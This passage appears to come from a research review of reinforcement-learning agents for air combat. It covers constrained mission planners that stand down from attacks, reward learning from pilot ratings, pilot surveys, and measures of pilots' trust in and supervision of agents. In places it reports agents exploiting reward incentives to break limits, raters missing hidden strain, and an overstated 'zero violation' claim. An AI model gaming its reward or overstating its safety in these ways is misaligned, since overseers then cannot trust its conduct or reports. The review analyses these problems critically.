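These figures support only limited conclusions because they come from five scenarios, one simulator and a small training budget. Many of the learners were still improving when training ended. The random seed also affected scores more than the choice among the best constrained methods, whose average scores differed by at most 0.011, while each method's score varied by 0.06 to 0.08 between runs.

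### A perfect record from doing nothing

In the two-situation example, a learner could have a perfect safety record by always deferring. *Deep Learning Based Situation Awareness for Multiple Missiles Evasion* (2024), which describes a decision aid for beyond-visual-range air combat, had already observed that the lowest-risk option is often to ignore the mission entirely.

CONCORD shows how often training under limits can fail to produce an effective attack. Bagci and colleagues count 30 results in Basin Ridge and Narrow Sea for the five methods that had limits and managed to learn. In 25 of them, the recommended plan launched no effective attack. The aircraft did not attack in 23 of these, and in the other two they attacked in all 200 missions but hit nothing and lost no one. Two more results were attacks that broke limits too often, and only three were effective attacks with no violations.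 The learner without limits found such an attack in three of its six results in these scenarios, and broke a limit in nearly every mission in the other three.

The training records suggest why. The learner without limits reached its good plans only after a phase in which about two-thirds of its missions in the scenario broke a limit. The certified-set learner could not go through such a phase because each violation stopped its exploration for about 20 missions. In two of its Basin Ridge runs, it attacked in only 58 and 64 of 1,200 exploratory missions, and 55 and 54 of those attacks broke a limit, so it never collected enough clean trials to certify an attack. In the remaining run, under the same allowance, it happened to try a better plan early, attacked 301 times with 46 violations, and later certified the plan.

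The allowance kept violations during training to about 4% of missions, compared with 35% to 54% for the learner without limits. Since simulated violations harm nobody, designers could allow many more during training and still apply the 5% limit to the finished policy. The researchers fixed the allowance before the main experiment and did not vary it, so they cannot say how much of the excessive caution it caused. They suggest steering exploration towards plans whose risk is still uncertain, or running more missions.

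A planner may stand down because no plan has passed the check yet or because no acceptable plan exists. More simulation may help in the first case but not the second, so a commander would need to know which applies. Bagci and colleagues also want developers to report, beside every violation rate, the share of missions without an attack and the effect of the attacks that went ahead.

Turning back halfway is also less safe than staying on the ground. The strike aircraft never launched in 14,567 test missions, and none of these missions broke a limit. In another 1,695, the aircraft launched but did not attack, and 386 of these missions broke a limit, most of them under the method that failed to learn.

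### The hand-written "doctrinal" planner

One of the fixed rules, labelled "doctrinal", attacked in nearly every mission, scored 0.488 and broke a limit in 31% of its tests. It had no violations in one scenario and 10 in 200 missions in another, but in Basin Ridge it lost crewed aircraft in 194 of 200 missions.

These figures are not evidence that learned planners beat doctrine. Bagci and colleagues wrote the rule for an earlier set of scenarios and did not adapt it, and they state that the label does not represent any force's doctrine. Human planners would normally revise a plan after studying the defences, but this rule could adjust only its choice of route. Its results do show that a human-readable rule is not necessarily safe, and that good results in one scenario do little to predict results in another.

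The learned planners were not very adaptable either. In 72 of 105 tests of recommended plans, the policy chose the same plan for all 200 variations of a scenario. The tests therefore show that certain plans withstand moderate changes in the layout, such as repositioned defences, but not that a policy would respond well to a scenario it had never trained on.

### From planning a strike to flying an aircraft

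CONCORD's percentages do not carry over to an agent that flies. The planner makes one choice before take-off, whereas a dogfighting agent makes many each second against an opponent that responds. The certified set also depends on an option that is always safe, in this case staying on the ground, and an aircraft in a fight may have no safe action left.

The measurement method does carry over. Developers of an agent with a 500-foot separation rule could report close passes separately for day and night and for each type of opponent, along with how often the agent avoided the fight.

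In *MSMAR-RL*, Zhao, Zhao and Li (2025) measured both success and violations for a simulated drone that had to close to within 300 metres of another while staying at least 1,000 metres from obstacles. They trained a pursuit policy and a separate recovery policy, which takes over when a risk model predicts danger several steps ahead. They say the work is strictly for civilian uses such as intercepting unauthorised drones.

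| Method | Successful pursuits | Safety rate | Time to success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pursuit without safety rules | 62% | 86.3% | 49 seconds |
| Penalty in the reward | 0% | 100% | – |
| Adjustable penalty (Lagrange multiplier) | 48% | 97.9% | 124 seconds |
| Recovery policy | 62% | 99.0% | 87 seconds |

The agent with a penalty in its reward never broke the rule, but it also never caught its target. A smaller penalty might have produced a useful agent, so this result does not show that penalties always fail. The recovery policy succeeded as often as unrestricted pursuit but took almost 80% longer. Comparing only success rates would have missed this delay, which might let the target escape in a real pursuit.

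All the success rates are multiples of one twenty-first, which suggests that each method was tested in only 21 games. The gap between 62% and 48% would then be three games, which could easily be due to chance.

Zhao and colleagues describe their framework as one of "zero constraint violation", but the drone broke the safety limit in about one game in five. The framework's safety rate is 99%, while only 81% of its games were free of danger from start to finish. For a rule such as minimum separation, the figure for whole games is more useful, because a single close pass can cause a collision.

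A penalty for breaking one rule can also make agents more cautious in general. This seems to have happened in the friendly-fire experiment described earlier, in which Selmonaj and colleagues saw more draws under the stricter penalty. Kills of opponents became slightly less frequent along with friendly kills.

The same study shows how an extra incentive can weaken a limit. To encourage good escapes, one version of the training gave escaping aircraft 0.1 points for every step spent far from their opponents at high speed. Aircraft lost 5 points for leaving the permitted area, so, ignoring discounting, 50 such steps were enough to cancel the penalty. Aircraft trained this way left the area more often than those trained only on penalties, and fewer of them survived.

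Research on other machines has found the same conflict between reward and safety. The survey *Physical AI* (2026) cites Safety Gym, a general benchmark for safe reinforcement learning, in which unconstrained learners earned high rewards but exceeded the safety limits.

Air combat researchers have paid less attention to keeping agents within operational limits. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Air Combat* (Pierron and Lahire, 2026) found 3 publications from 2017 with both "reinforcement learning" and "air combat" in the title, and 48 from 2023. Its abstract lists scale, transfer to real aircraft, uneven fights and computing needs as persistent challenges, but does not mention keeping to rules or limits. Bagci and colleagues reviewed studies of mission planning and simulated air combat, and knew of none among them that had set an accepted violation rate for operational limits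 and tested it on new missions.

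## Simulation studies: learning pilots' standards from ratings and recorded flights

Some of the standards pilots apply are harder to define than a fuel reserve or a 500-foot separation. Bewley, Lawry and Richards (2023), in *Learning Interpretable Models of Aircraft Handling Behaviour*, observe that experts recognise good handling of a fast jet when they see it but cannot always explain what makes it good. Experts may agree that a pilot chasing another aircraft should react quickly and fly smoothly, yet define both qualities differently and disagree about which matters more.

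Writing such a standard as a formula is slow. The researchers spent several hours on formulas for three simple flying tasks before the resulting flights looked reasonable, and the one for a landing approach has 15 terms. The alternative is to infer the standard from people's judgements or from recorded flights.

### Reward trees: from comparisons to readable rules

Bewley and colleagues use preference-based reward learning, in which a rater watches two flights and picks the better one. *Reward Learning with Trees* (Bewley, Lawry and colleagues, 2022), an earlier version of the work, explains that they ask for comparisons instead of scores because a rater who gives scores has to keep a scale in mind, and that scale can shift during a long session.

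The program turns the choices into a reward tree, a set of yes-or-no questions about the aircraft's situation at each moment. Every path through the questions ends in a "leaf" with a fixed reward. The process is a loop:

1. The agent flies, and the rater compares the new flight with a few earlier ones.
2. The program gives each flight a score that fits the rater's choices as well as possible.
3. It builds a tree by adding one question at a time, always choosing the question that leaves the fewest comparisons wrongly predicted. It then removes questions that contribute too little.
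4. The agent uses the tree as its reward and flies again.

Step 2 assumes that raters usually prefer the flight with the higher score but sometimes make mistakes, mostly when the scores are close. If flights $i$ and $j$ have scores $g_i$ and $g_j$, the probability that the rater prefers $j$ is

$$P(j \text{ preferred to } i) = \frac{1}{1+e^{\,g_i-g_j}}$$

Equal scores give 50%, and a lead of one point gives 73%.

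A score covers a whole flight, but the agent needs a reward at every moment. The program therefore spreads each flight's score evenly over its duration. The reward in a leaf is the average of these per-second scores over all the time that flights spent there:

$$r_\ell = \frac{\sum_i n_{i\ell}\,(g_i/T_i)}{\sum_i n_{i\ell}}$$

Here $n_{i\ell}$ is the number of seconds that flight $i$ spent in leaf $\ell$, and $T_i$ is the flight's length in seconds. In an invented example, an aircraft follows a leader in three 20-second flights, A, B and C. The rater liked A best and C least, and the flights' scores per second are 1.0 for A, 0.6 for B and 0 for C. The tree splits first on whether the aircraft is below 5,000 feet and, if it is not, on whether it is close to the leader.

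| Leaf | Seconds in A | Seconds in B | Seconds in C | Reward per second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 5,000 feet | 0 | 0 | 5 | 0 |
| Above 5,000 feet, close to the leader | 15 | 5 | 10 | 0.60 |
| Above 5,000 feet, far from the leader | 5 | 15 | 5 | 0.56 |

The tree ranks the flights correctly and discourages flying low. But the rater may have disliked C only because it flew low for five seconds, and the program also counts its ten seconds close to the leader as bad flying. Without C, the reward for staying close would be 0.90. Adding some flights that stay close without going low would help to separate the effects of distance and altitude on the ratings.

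### How well the trees worked

In their 2023 experiments, Bewley and colleagues made all the comparisons with their own formulas instead of asking pilots. For each task, they compared 1,000 pairs from 200 simulated flights, about 5% of the possible pairs. Using formulas let them measure how well the program recovered a known standard, which is impossible when the standard exists only in a pilot's head.

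They compared reward trees with neural networks, the usual choice for a learned reward. In the table, 0 means the agent did as well as one that used the formula directly, and 1 means it did as badly as random control movements. The figures are medians of ten runs.

| Task | Neural network | Reward tree | Reward tree with the original way of choosing questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turn onto another aircraft's straight path | 0.00 | 0.12 | 0.28 |
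| Chase an erratic aircraft | −0.03 | 0.04 | 0.13 |
| Approach a runway | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.06 |

Agents trained with the readable tree rewards therefore flew slightly worse than those trained with the networks. A negative figure means the agent beat the one with the formula, perhaps because the learned reward gave it better guidance along the way. In two of the tasks, the trees predicted the direction of the comparisons better than the networks did, but their agents flew worse, so a reward's agreement with raters only imperfectly predicts how its agent will fly.

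The best tree for the chase task had 17 leaves, and a reader can check its rules against the formula. The formula imposed a large penalty below a set altitude, and the tree contained exactly that limit. The tree's agent broke the limit in 8 of 500 flights. A reader can also trace the limit to the comparisons behind it. In all 49 comparisons between a flight that went below the limit and one from the neighbouring leaf, the formula had rated the higher flight as better. A pilot who disputed a rule could look up the judgements behind it in the same way.

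The formula also favoured a distance of 20 units from the other aircraft, which the tree did not capture. The smallest distance in any of its questions was 43.3, so it contained no minimum separation. The agent still flew well by the formula's standard, but an air force would want to know about the omission before relying on the tree. The same gap would be much harder to find in a neural network. Bewley and colleagues expect real applications to combine learned rewards with some hand-written knowledge, and a separation rule is an obvious candidate.

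Results held up fairly well with a quarter of the data, or when up to about 20% of the comparisons were wrong. Needing less data matters because pilots' time is expensive. Watching 1,000 pairs of 20-second flights at normal speed would take about 11 hours, and 250 pairs would take less than three.

But the formulas used in place of pilots suited the method unusually well. They added up a value for each moment, as the method assumes, and used only quantities among the 30 available to the program. A pilot might care about the order of events or about something the program does not record. A pilot's errors may also follow a pattern, which more comparisons would reinforce. Bewley and colleagues leave tests with real experts to future work.

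### What happened with human raters

Bewley and Lecue (2021), in *Interpretable Preference-based Reinforcement Learning with Tree-Structured Reward Functions*, had tested the original method with human ratings, though not with pilots or on air combat. Sixty-two survey participants compared recorded attempts at four simple tasks. About 600 comparisons, roughly an hour of human effort, were enough for agents to learn to balance a pole and land a simulated spacecraft. The method failed on the other two tasks, which involved a maze and a robot car.

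In the car task, the goal could be anywhere, but the car always started facing right. Most of the successful recordings therefore showed it driving straight ahead. The resulting tree rewarded staying in a narrow corridor, and some agents drove straight on even when the goal was behind them. Bewley and Lecue call this causal confusion, where the tree rewards something that often accompanies good behaviour instead of the good behaviour itself. In air combat, if most of the highly rated fights began with a height advantage, a tree might reward height even where it was useless.

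Ending the ratings too early can also teach an agent the wrong behaviour. In another test, one person rated a spacecraft agent as it learned. When the ratings covered only its first 100 attempts, the tree rewarded getting close to the ground at any speed, and the agent learned to crash. Spreading the same number of ratings over more of the training produced soft landings.

Merk, Geles and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Acrobatic Flight from Preferences*, applied preference-based learning to a 220-gram drone, using neural networks rather than trees. One person compared 1,064 pairs of simulated clips and gave 1,000 usable answers. Rating and training together took under five hours. The resulting policy flew loops on the real drone without further training. The researchers also taught the drone a vertical figure of eight from human ratings, with no hand-written reward.

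The rater had also written a reward formula for the loops. Excluding ties, the formula matched the rater's own choices only 60.7% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Merk and colleagues conclude that formulas miss qualities such as smoothness and timing. That is plausible, but the figure probably overstates the problem. The clips lasted only 1.25 seconds, and the program chose many of the pairs because its reward models disagreed about them, so these pairs were probably harder than average to judge. Some of the mismatch may also be due to the rater's inconsistency, since the study does not report how often the rater would make the same choice twice.

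### Priorities that a user can change after training

A learned reward still leaves the agent with one fixed standard, whereas an instructor may want a cautious opponent in the morning and a reckless one in the afternoon. Källström and Heintz (2019), in *Tunable Dynamics in Agent-Based Simulation using Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, train a single agent for a whole range of priorities. The reward is a weighted sum of events,

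$$r_t = \sum_k w_k\, e_{t,k}$$

where $e_{t,k}$ records whether event $k$, such as a collision, happened at step $t$, and $w_k$ is its weight. Before each training run, the program draws new weights at random and shows them to the agent as part of its observation. The agent thus learns how to behave under many different weights, and a user can later choose them without retraining it.

The first tests took place in grid worlds, simple games on a board of 8 by 8 squares. In one, the agent had to collect two items and could take a forbidden shortcut along a road with moving cars. The same agent gave these averages under four settings:

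| Setting | Steps to finish | Steps on the road | Collisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always safe | 28.6 | 0.02 | 0.00 |
| Slow and safe | 25.3 | 5.80 | 0.26 |
| Fast and safe | 20.9 | 6.65 | 0.44 |
| Always fast | 14.2 | 6.07 | 2.14 |

The weights clearly changed the agent's behaviour, but in the two middle settings the adjustable agent collided about 70% more often than agents trained for that setting alone, even though it had twice as much training. In the fastest setting it did better than the specialised agent, because the specialised agent had settled into often taking the long way round. O'Callaghan and Mannion (2021) later used the same approach to switch agents between cooperation and competition, again in grid worlds.

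Källström and Heintz acknowledge that a weighted sum may miss some compromises, as with policy C in the earlier invented example. The permitted range for the road rule also included zero, so a user could switch the rule off. In an air force, that would mean waiving a training rule, and the designers would have to decide who may do so.

*Agent Coordination in Air Combat Simulation using Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Källström and Heintz, 2020) moved on to simulated pilots that have to work together. *Adaptive Agent-Based Simulation for Individualized Training* (Källström, 2020) reports that even seemingly simple air combat scenarios were difficult, partly because they can require hundreds or thousands of decisions, whereas a run in the road game ended after at most 50. The grid results therefore show that one agent can hold many sets of priorities, but they do not yet show that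 an instructor could adjust a capable air combat agent this way.

### Copying 30 flights by one pilot

Pilots can also fly demonstrations instead of judging flights. *Integrating Simulation and Machine Learning for Autonomous Aerial Combat Agents*, the study that put a learned policy into a behaviour tree, also trained models to imitate a Brazilian Air Force pilot. The pilot flew one manoeuvre 30 times in an F-16 simulator, always from the same starting point. The models learned to predict the pilot's pitch, roll and throttle commands, and were tested on nine recordings kept out of training.

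Each score below is the share of the variation in the pilot's commands that a model explained, with 1 being perfect. Some models received only basic measurements such as altitude and attitude, while others also received speeds, turn rates and accelerations. The researchers then added synthetic flights that another model had generated from the real ones.

| Model | Measurements | Real flights only | With 150 synthetic flights added |
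|---|---|---|---|
| Without memory | Basic | 0.32 | 0.44 |
| Without memory | Full | 0.73 | 0.40 |
| With memory of the last few moments | Basic | 0.67 | 0.68 |
| With memory of the last few moments | Full | 0.97 | 0.94 |

A small set of recordings was enough to predict one pilot's commands very well if the model had a memory, though it was less accurate without full measurements. Memory helps because speed can be calculated from successive positions. The best model was most accurate on roll and least accurate when the pilot moved the throttle abruptly.

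Synthetic flights clearly helped only the model that lacked both memory and full measurements. They made every model with full measurements worse, and the more synthetic flights the researchers added, the worse those models became. The synthetic flights differed slightly from the real ones but added no new information about how the pilot flies.

These scores do not show that the models can fly the manoeuvre. Each test prediction started from a situation the pilot had reached, so the test could not reveal drift, the usual weakness of imitation learning. The recordings also include no other starting points or pilots. Without other pilots for comparison, training cannot separate this pilot's good practice from personal habit. Dantas and colleagues plan to record more pilots and manoeuvres and to compare the results with real flights.

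### Following a test pilot's flight path

Cilan, Demir and colleagues (2026), in *Perfecting Aircraft Maneuvers with Reinforcement Learning*, avoid drift by training agents to reproduce how the aircraft moved in a pilot's flight rather than the pilot's commands. Test pilots at Turkish Aerospace flew each manoeuvre in a simulator, and the researchers kept one flight per manoeuvre as a reference. At each moment, the agent earns reward for matching the reference's roll, climb angle, heading and speed, and loses reward for moving the controls abruptly. Because it finds its own commands, it can learn to return to the path after a deviation. The agents could fly several manoeuvres in succession, starting each from wherever the last had ended.

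The researchers regarded some of the variation in the pilots' flights as noise, so they also drew idealised references by hand. Agents that followed these flew more smoothly but seemed less human. The better reference depends on the use. A student learning a loop may benefit from a clean demonstration, but training against a simulated opponent that never wavers could lead pilots to expect steadier flying than they will meet in a real enemy.

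Cilan and colleagues say that their agents match the quality of a professional pilot and that test pilots took part in the evaluation. They give no ratings from those pilots, so the comparison rests mainly on plots of how closely the agents followed their references. The value of a close match also depends on the quality of the reference. Pilots flew the reference manoeuvres at around 4,000 feet because most were displays for spectators, and some of the agents flew less accurately at other altitudes. In American practice combat, 4,000 feet would be below the floor for unrestricted manoeuvring.

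### Whose standard does the agent learn?

These studies use very little human input: one rater for the drone, one pilot for the 30 recordings, one flight for each Turkish reference and nobody for the jet reward trees. More raters would help to separate a profession's standard from one person's taste, but adding raters is not enough by itself. In the maze task, Bewley and Lecue failed with the pooled choices of 62 people who had judged a fixed set of recordings, but succeeded with one person who kept rating the agent as it learned. The choice of flights to judge may therefore matter as much as the number of raters.

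Adding raters also introduces disagreement, which pooling can hide. Suppose six out of ten pilots always prefer a fast, rough flight to a slow, smooth one, and the other four always prefer the opposite. The scoring formula gives the fast flight a lead of about 0.4 points. It would give the same lead if all ten pilots were nearly indifferent and each chose the fast flight 60% of the time. In the first case, the agent learns the majority's view, and its reward does not reflect the minority's. Bewley and colleagues suggest fitting a separate tree for each expert and comparing them, which would expose the split. They have not tried this, and Merk and colleagues leave agreement between raters to future work, so nobody in these studies measured how far pilots differ.

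Pilots' standards may also reflect the limits of their bodies. The landing formula in the reward-tree study, for example, subtracted points for g-force. A program that copies pilots' flights may show the same restraint in hard turns even when nobody is aboard. But gentle flying also reduces stress on the airframe and saves energy, and an opponent in pilot training should usually have human limits. The recordings come from simulators, which ordinarily cannot reproduce sustained acceleration, so they may contain less of this restraint than real flights would. None of these studies compared agents trained with and without this restraint, so how much it reduces performance is unknown.

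Raters can reward only what they can see. Merk and colleagues point out that people watching a drone see its path but not its energy use or how fast it rotates, and that their judgement depends on the viewing angle. An agent could earn good ratings with flying that looks smooth but strains the aircraft. Expert review does not reliably catch such differences. Subject matter experts reviewed the synthetic Brazilian flights, but those flights still made the better-informed models less accurate. However, the drone trained on human ratings flew its loops in reality, so what the rater saw was enough for that task. Designers can also measure what raters miss and add it to the reward, as Cilan and colleagues did with their penalty for abrupt control movements.

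## Studies of pilots: what they want from agents and how well they supervise them

Ratings and recorded flights show what pilots like in particular manoeuvres. Researchers have also asked pilots directly what they want from an agent and measured how they behave while an agent flies.

### What pilots want from a training opponent

Källström and colleagues interviewed three pilots repeatedly and then surveyed 25. All were experienced fighter pilots from the Swedish Air Force or test pilots from the manufacturer Saab. Respondents rated how important nine qualities of simulated pilots were for each of three kinds of training, on a scale from 1 to 10. Basic training teaches a pilot to fly a new aircraft type and operate its systems. Tactical procedure training covers sensors, data links and weapons in typical combat situations, and mission training prepares teams for whole operations. The table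 compares basic training with mission training.

| Quality of the agent | Basic training | Mission training |
|---|---|---|
| Instructors can make it behave the same way every time | Important | Important, but with more disagreement |
| Uses advanced tactics | Moderately important | Very important |
| Follows doctrine | Fairly important | More important |
| Is a challenging opponent | Unimportant | Important |
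| Is an intelligent wingman | Less important | Important |
| Talks over the radio | Middling, with wide disagreement | Middling, with wide disagreement |
| Performs realistically, with mistakes | Less important | Important |
| Brings an element of surprise | Less important | More important |
| Instructors can explain its behaviour afterwards | Very important | Very important |

Explainability scored highly at every stage. Training sessions end with a debriefing, and trainees learn little from a missile shot if nobody can tell them why the opponent fired. Gorton and colleagues, who summarise the survey in their review, stress that the pilots thought predictable agents essential in basic training and wanted challenging ones only later. A pilot learning to use a new sensor doesn't need an inventive enemy, but in advanced training a predictable one is a problem because trainees memorise how the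 scenario unfolds.

The pilots also said that advanced tactics are not enough by themselves. Mission training prepares a team for a particular adversary, so the agent should use that adversary's standard manoeuvres, attack the targets it would attack and retreat when it would retreat. Källström and colleagues conclude that any learning method for such agents needs a way to build in doctrine. But the pilots also liked the idea of an agent that finds and exploits flaws in human tactics. To train such an agent, the researchers suggest rewarding little except winning, so that new tactics can emerge.

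Training opponents should also make mistakes. Human role-players adjust to the trainee's level and sometimes make small deliberate errors for the trainee to exploit. An agent trained to maximise its wins is not rewarded for doing this. A rule that lowers a training opponent's win rate may therefore do no harm, because the opponent's purpose is to help the trainee learn.

Källström and colleagues acknowledge that 25 pilots may not represent the whole profession. The respondents also rated statements about agents rather than agents they had just flown against, so their stated preferences may differ from what they would like in practice.

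### Working with learned agents on an air-policing task

The same researchers ran a small experiment that teamed people with learned agents. In the simulated task, three defending aircraft had to escort intruders out of protected airspace by flying within 5 km of them. The agents learned from a shared reward that increased as each intruder's nearest defender got closer to it, so to do well the team had to send one aircraft to each intruder.

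For the test, the researchers replaced one of the agents with a person. They also moved the aircraft closer together, which made it harder to decide who should intercept which intruder. The three participants were simulator engineers, two of whom were also experienced pilots, though not of fighters. Each flew five two-minute scenarios with a joystick and a map display. A team succeeded if it intercepted every intruder in time.

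Mixed teams and all-agent teams both succeeded 80% of the time, and mixed teams earned slightly more reward. If the mixed teams' figure covers all 15 of their flights, they succeeded in 12, which is compatible with a true success rate of about 52% to 96%. The experiment is too small to show whether a person helps or hinders the team.

When a person and an agent headed for the same intruder, the person usually noticed first and switched to another, while the agent might carry on. This was the participants' main complaint. They found the map useful but also wanted to know which intruder each agent had chosen.

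The agents could not provide this information because their policy chose a turn every second and never explicitly selected a target. Källström and colleagues suggest having agents choose a target and leaving the turns to other software, so that agents could send their choice over the data link. This would make agents easier to work with. It would also make them easier to supervise, because a person could see the chosen target before the aircraft acted on it.

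The agents also turned constantly, while the people mostly flew straight. Nothing in the reward discouraged hard turning. A penalty on aggressive control might fix that, and so might the switch to higher-level choices.

### What pilots want from a wingman

Pilots want some of the same things from a drone that flies on their side, but their priorities differ. Mark Jbeily, a US Navy tactics instructor, described these priorities in TWZ's *Navy Fighter Pilots Need To Gain Trust In Pilotless Wingmen By Actually*. He said a pilot's wings are a sign of trust because they show that the wearer has been through an established training pipeline and will behave in a standardised way. He wants a drone's behaviour to be "repeatable, consistent", and a thorough debriefing on why it did what it did. He also thinks pilots need to fly with real drones, though much of the training can happen in simulators.

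The Swedish pilots valued surprising behaviour in an advanced opponent, but it is a fault in a wingman. An agent that has learned to be hard for enemies to predict may also be hard for its own side to predict. Doctrine partly solves this problem, because if the agent keeps to standard formations and altitudes, its partners know roughly where it will be, even if they cannot predict its next turn.

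What pilots want also changes with experience. According to Autonomy Global's *An Inside Look at the Air Force's Robot Wingmen*, US pilots working with drone wingmen at first demanded as much information and detailed control as possible. After many repetitions, especially in simulators, they asked for less data. This reduced their mental load but also left them with less information for noticing faults. Whether the change was an improvement depends on how reliable the drones were, and the pilots' growing confidence does not prove that they were reliable.

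*The Complex Relationship of AI Ethics and Trust in Human–AI Teaming* draws on interviews with 14 US Air Force pilots about autonomous teammates. The pilots saw themselves as something like parents to a machine that was still developing. They would feel responsible for its behaviour and would not necessarily stop trusting it if it acted unethically. They probably would stop trusting a machine they considered mature if it did the same. To trust it again, they would want to understand how it had reached its decision.

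Because of this tolerance, a pilot may treat a serious breach as a learner's error and keep using an agent that ought to be grounded. But the pilots interviewed only described what they expected to do, and none of them had to decide about a real breach in a cockpit during the study.

### Calibrated trust

Researchers use the term calibrated trust for reliance that matches how reliable the agent really is. Taylor (2022), in *Toward Calibrating Trust in Autonomy*, applies it to dogfighting. Glenn Taylor works at SoarTech, one of the eight companies in the AlphaDogfight Trials. He uses three probabilities from earlier research by Okamura and Yamada: $P_{\text{auto}}$ is the chance that the agent succeeds at a task, $P_{\text{man}}$ is the chance that the person would succeed, and $P_{\text{trust}}$ is the person's estimate of the agent's chance. Two combinations cause trouble:

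$$\text{Over-trust: } P_{\text{trust}} > P_{\text{man}} > P_{\text{auto}} \qquad\qquad \text{Under-trust: } P_{\text{trust}} < P_{\text{man}} < P_{\text{auto}}$$

A pilot who over-trusts the agent leaves it in control when taking over would be better. A pilot who under-trusts it takes over, or never engages it, when leaving it alone would be better. According to Mator and Piper in *The contagion effect of trust in multi-UAV systems*, over-trust usually leaves a person poorly aware of the situation and slow to take control, while under-trust usually raises workload and leaves less attention for everything else.

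An invented example shows why more trust is not always better. Suppose that an agent handles 90% of ordinary situations well but only 50% of unusual ones, that one situation in five is unusual, and that the pilot would handle 80% of either kind. The results depend on when the pilot relies on the agent:

| Pilot's reliance on the agent | Situations handled well |
|---|---|
| Never | 80% |
| Always | 82% |
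| Only in ordinary situations | 88% |

Trusting the agent completely rather than not at all gains two points, while trusting it only in the right situations gains eight. To calibrate their trust well, pilots need to know when the agent is weak, because a pilot who knows only its average, 82%, would rely on it everywhere and over-trust it in every unusual situation.

The inequalities don't account for the pilot's other work or for different measures of success, both of which matter in a cockpit. Handing over the flying frees the pilot's attention for the rest of the mission, so it can be sensible to rely on an agent that flies slightly worse than the pilot would. An agent could also win 95% of its fights but stay at least 500 feet from other aircraft in only 60% of them. A pilot might then be right to trust it to win but not to follow the training rules.

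Taylor's team tried to improve calibration with cues in a virtual-reality helmet display. One cue showed whether the agent judged its position to be offensive, neutral or defensive. Another estimated the chance of winning in the next 30 seconds, and a third warned of upcoming hard turns. Pilots found the position cue useful, though some wanted to see it only when they were on the defensive. The win estimate was hard to compute and would be of little use if unreliable. The turn warning was not fully working when pilots evaluated it.

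Agents also revised their assessments several times a second, so the designers had to slow the display enough for people to follow. Taylor adds that a display meant to calibrate trust must sometimes lower the pilot's trust in the agent, and a company selling the agent may be reluctant to build such a display. None of the three cues showed whether the agent was about to break a separation rule or fire at the wrong aircraft.

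### Turning glances into a measure of trust

Asking pilots during a flight how much they trust an agent interrupts them, and asking afterwards relies on memory. Researchers at the University of Iowa therefore looked for signs of trust that instruments could record during the flight. Javorsek outlined the basic method in his briefing. The pilot divides their attention between a semi-automated dogfight and a commander's task, while eye tracking in the helmet records where they look. A pilot who trusts the agent should look mostly at the commander's task instead of repeatedly checking the dogfight.

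Highland, Schnell and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Human Objective Real-Time Trust of Autonomy Measures for Combat Aviation*, tried this with nine pilots in real aircraft. Each pilot experienced nine dogfight scenarios, managing a mission while watching an autonomous agent control the aircraft they were sitting in. From this human-on-the-loop arrangement, the researchers derived three possible indicators of trust:

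- how the pilot used the option to disengage the agent
- the cross-check ratio, which reflects how much the pilot looked over to check on the agent
- the pilot's mental workload, measured in real time

Each indicator is ambiguous by itself. A pilot may stop checking the agent because they are confident in it or because the mission task has become too demanding to leave. The workload measure can help distinguish these two reasons. A pilot may also disengage the agent because they distrust it in general or because it has just made a mistake.

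Highland and colleagues validated the indicators against conventional questionnaires, which suggests that the indicators reflect how much trust pilots feel. They left it to later work to determine whether that trust was appropriate, too high or too low. That requires a separate measure of how well the agent was flying, because a pilot who hardly looks at the agent produces the same reading whether it flies well or badly.

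In *Measuring Perceived Agent Appropriateness in a Live-Flight Human-Autonomy Teaming Scenario* (Lyons, Highland and colleagues, 2024), six students at the US Air Force Test Pilot School judged an "agent" that was a human pilot following an agent's directions. This is a safe way to study dogfights in the air, but a person may smooth out or refuse a manoeuvre that software would fly exactly as computed. The students' ratings of how appropriately the "agent" behaved varied with the difficulty of its opponent, so trust that pilots build up against one type of opponent may not carry over to another.

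DARPA paid for part of this work because it wanted pilots to manage a battle while an agent flew the dogfight. According to DARPA's *ACE Program's AI Agents Transition from Simulation to Live Flight* (2023), the Test Pilot School also held a simulator event in January 2023 to gauge "pilot-agent alignment". The announcement does not define the phrase or give the results, so it adds little to the evidence.

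Disengagements are also a common measure of the machine itself. Javorsek notes that self-driving car companies count the miles between disengagements, and he proposes counting flight hours for combat aircraft. He also cites an estimate that a self-driving car would need to drive 275 million miles to show that it is as trustworthy as a human driver, and asks how many hours the Air Force has.

Another weakness of the measure is that it records pilots' decisions, so pilots who trust a poor agent too much will disengage it too seldom and make it look good. The Air Force Research Laboratory's *USAF Test Pilot School and DARPA announce breakthrough in aerospace machine learning* reports that safety pilots on the X-62A never needed to switch off the AI during its dogfights. That was encouraging mainly because those pilots were watching closely and had no battle to manage.

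### Directing the pilot's attention

A system might be able to redirect pilots who look at the wrong thing at the wrong time. Smith and Schnell (2026), in *Calibrating Pilot Awareness in Autonomous Combat Aircraft*, tested an attention calibration system in live flight. It is meant to help pilots divide their attention between monitoring the agent for safety and doing their other work. Participants carried out tasks related to the fight, with and without the system, while the aircraft manoeuvred with agents "simulated to be in control". The researchers recorded gaze, head position, workload, trust and task performance.

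With the system, pilots performed better on their tasks, trusted the agent more and had a lower workload. The better performance at a lower workload suggests that at least some of their monitoring without the system was wasted.

The rise in trust is harder to interpret, because it is an improvement if pilots had trusted the agent too little but a danger if they had already trusted it enough. Higher task performance doesn't show which is the case, since a pilot who stops watching the agent altogether also has more time for the task. A stronger test would make the agent fail at unexpected moments and measure how quickly pilots notice with and without the system. If pilots trusted the agent more with the system and also noticed its failures sooner, their trust would be better calibrated as well as higher.

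In a related thesis, *An exploration of pilot workload and attention in autonomously piloted fighter aircraft*, Thompson (2022) set out to identify which parts of a dogfight raise the supervising pilot's workload, looking at factors such as the distance between the aircraft and their relative positions. This matters for design because a pilot may be too busy to respond to a warning when the agent most needs watching.

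### Several drones at once

The Iowa pilots watched one agent fly one aircraft, but air forces are preparing for pilots to direct several. *Air Force advances human-machine teaming with autonomous collaborative platforms* (Hodges, 2025) describes a 2025 training event in Florida in which F-16 and F-15E pilots each controlled two XQ-58A drones. Navy F-35 pilots have since controlled several drones at once from touchscreen tablets in a simulator, according to *Navy F35 pilots train to wield drones with touchscreen tablets* (Fletcher, 2026). An Air Force general said in January 2025 that one fighter could control more drones than the service had expected, but Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Now CCAs Can Do Things 'We Didn't Think Were Possible'* reports that the number is classified.

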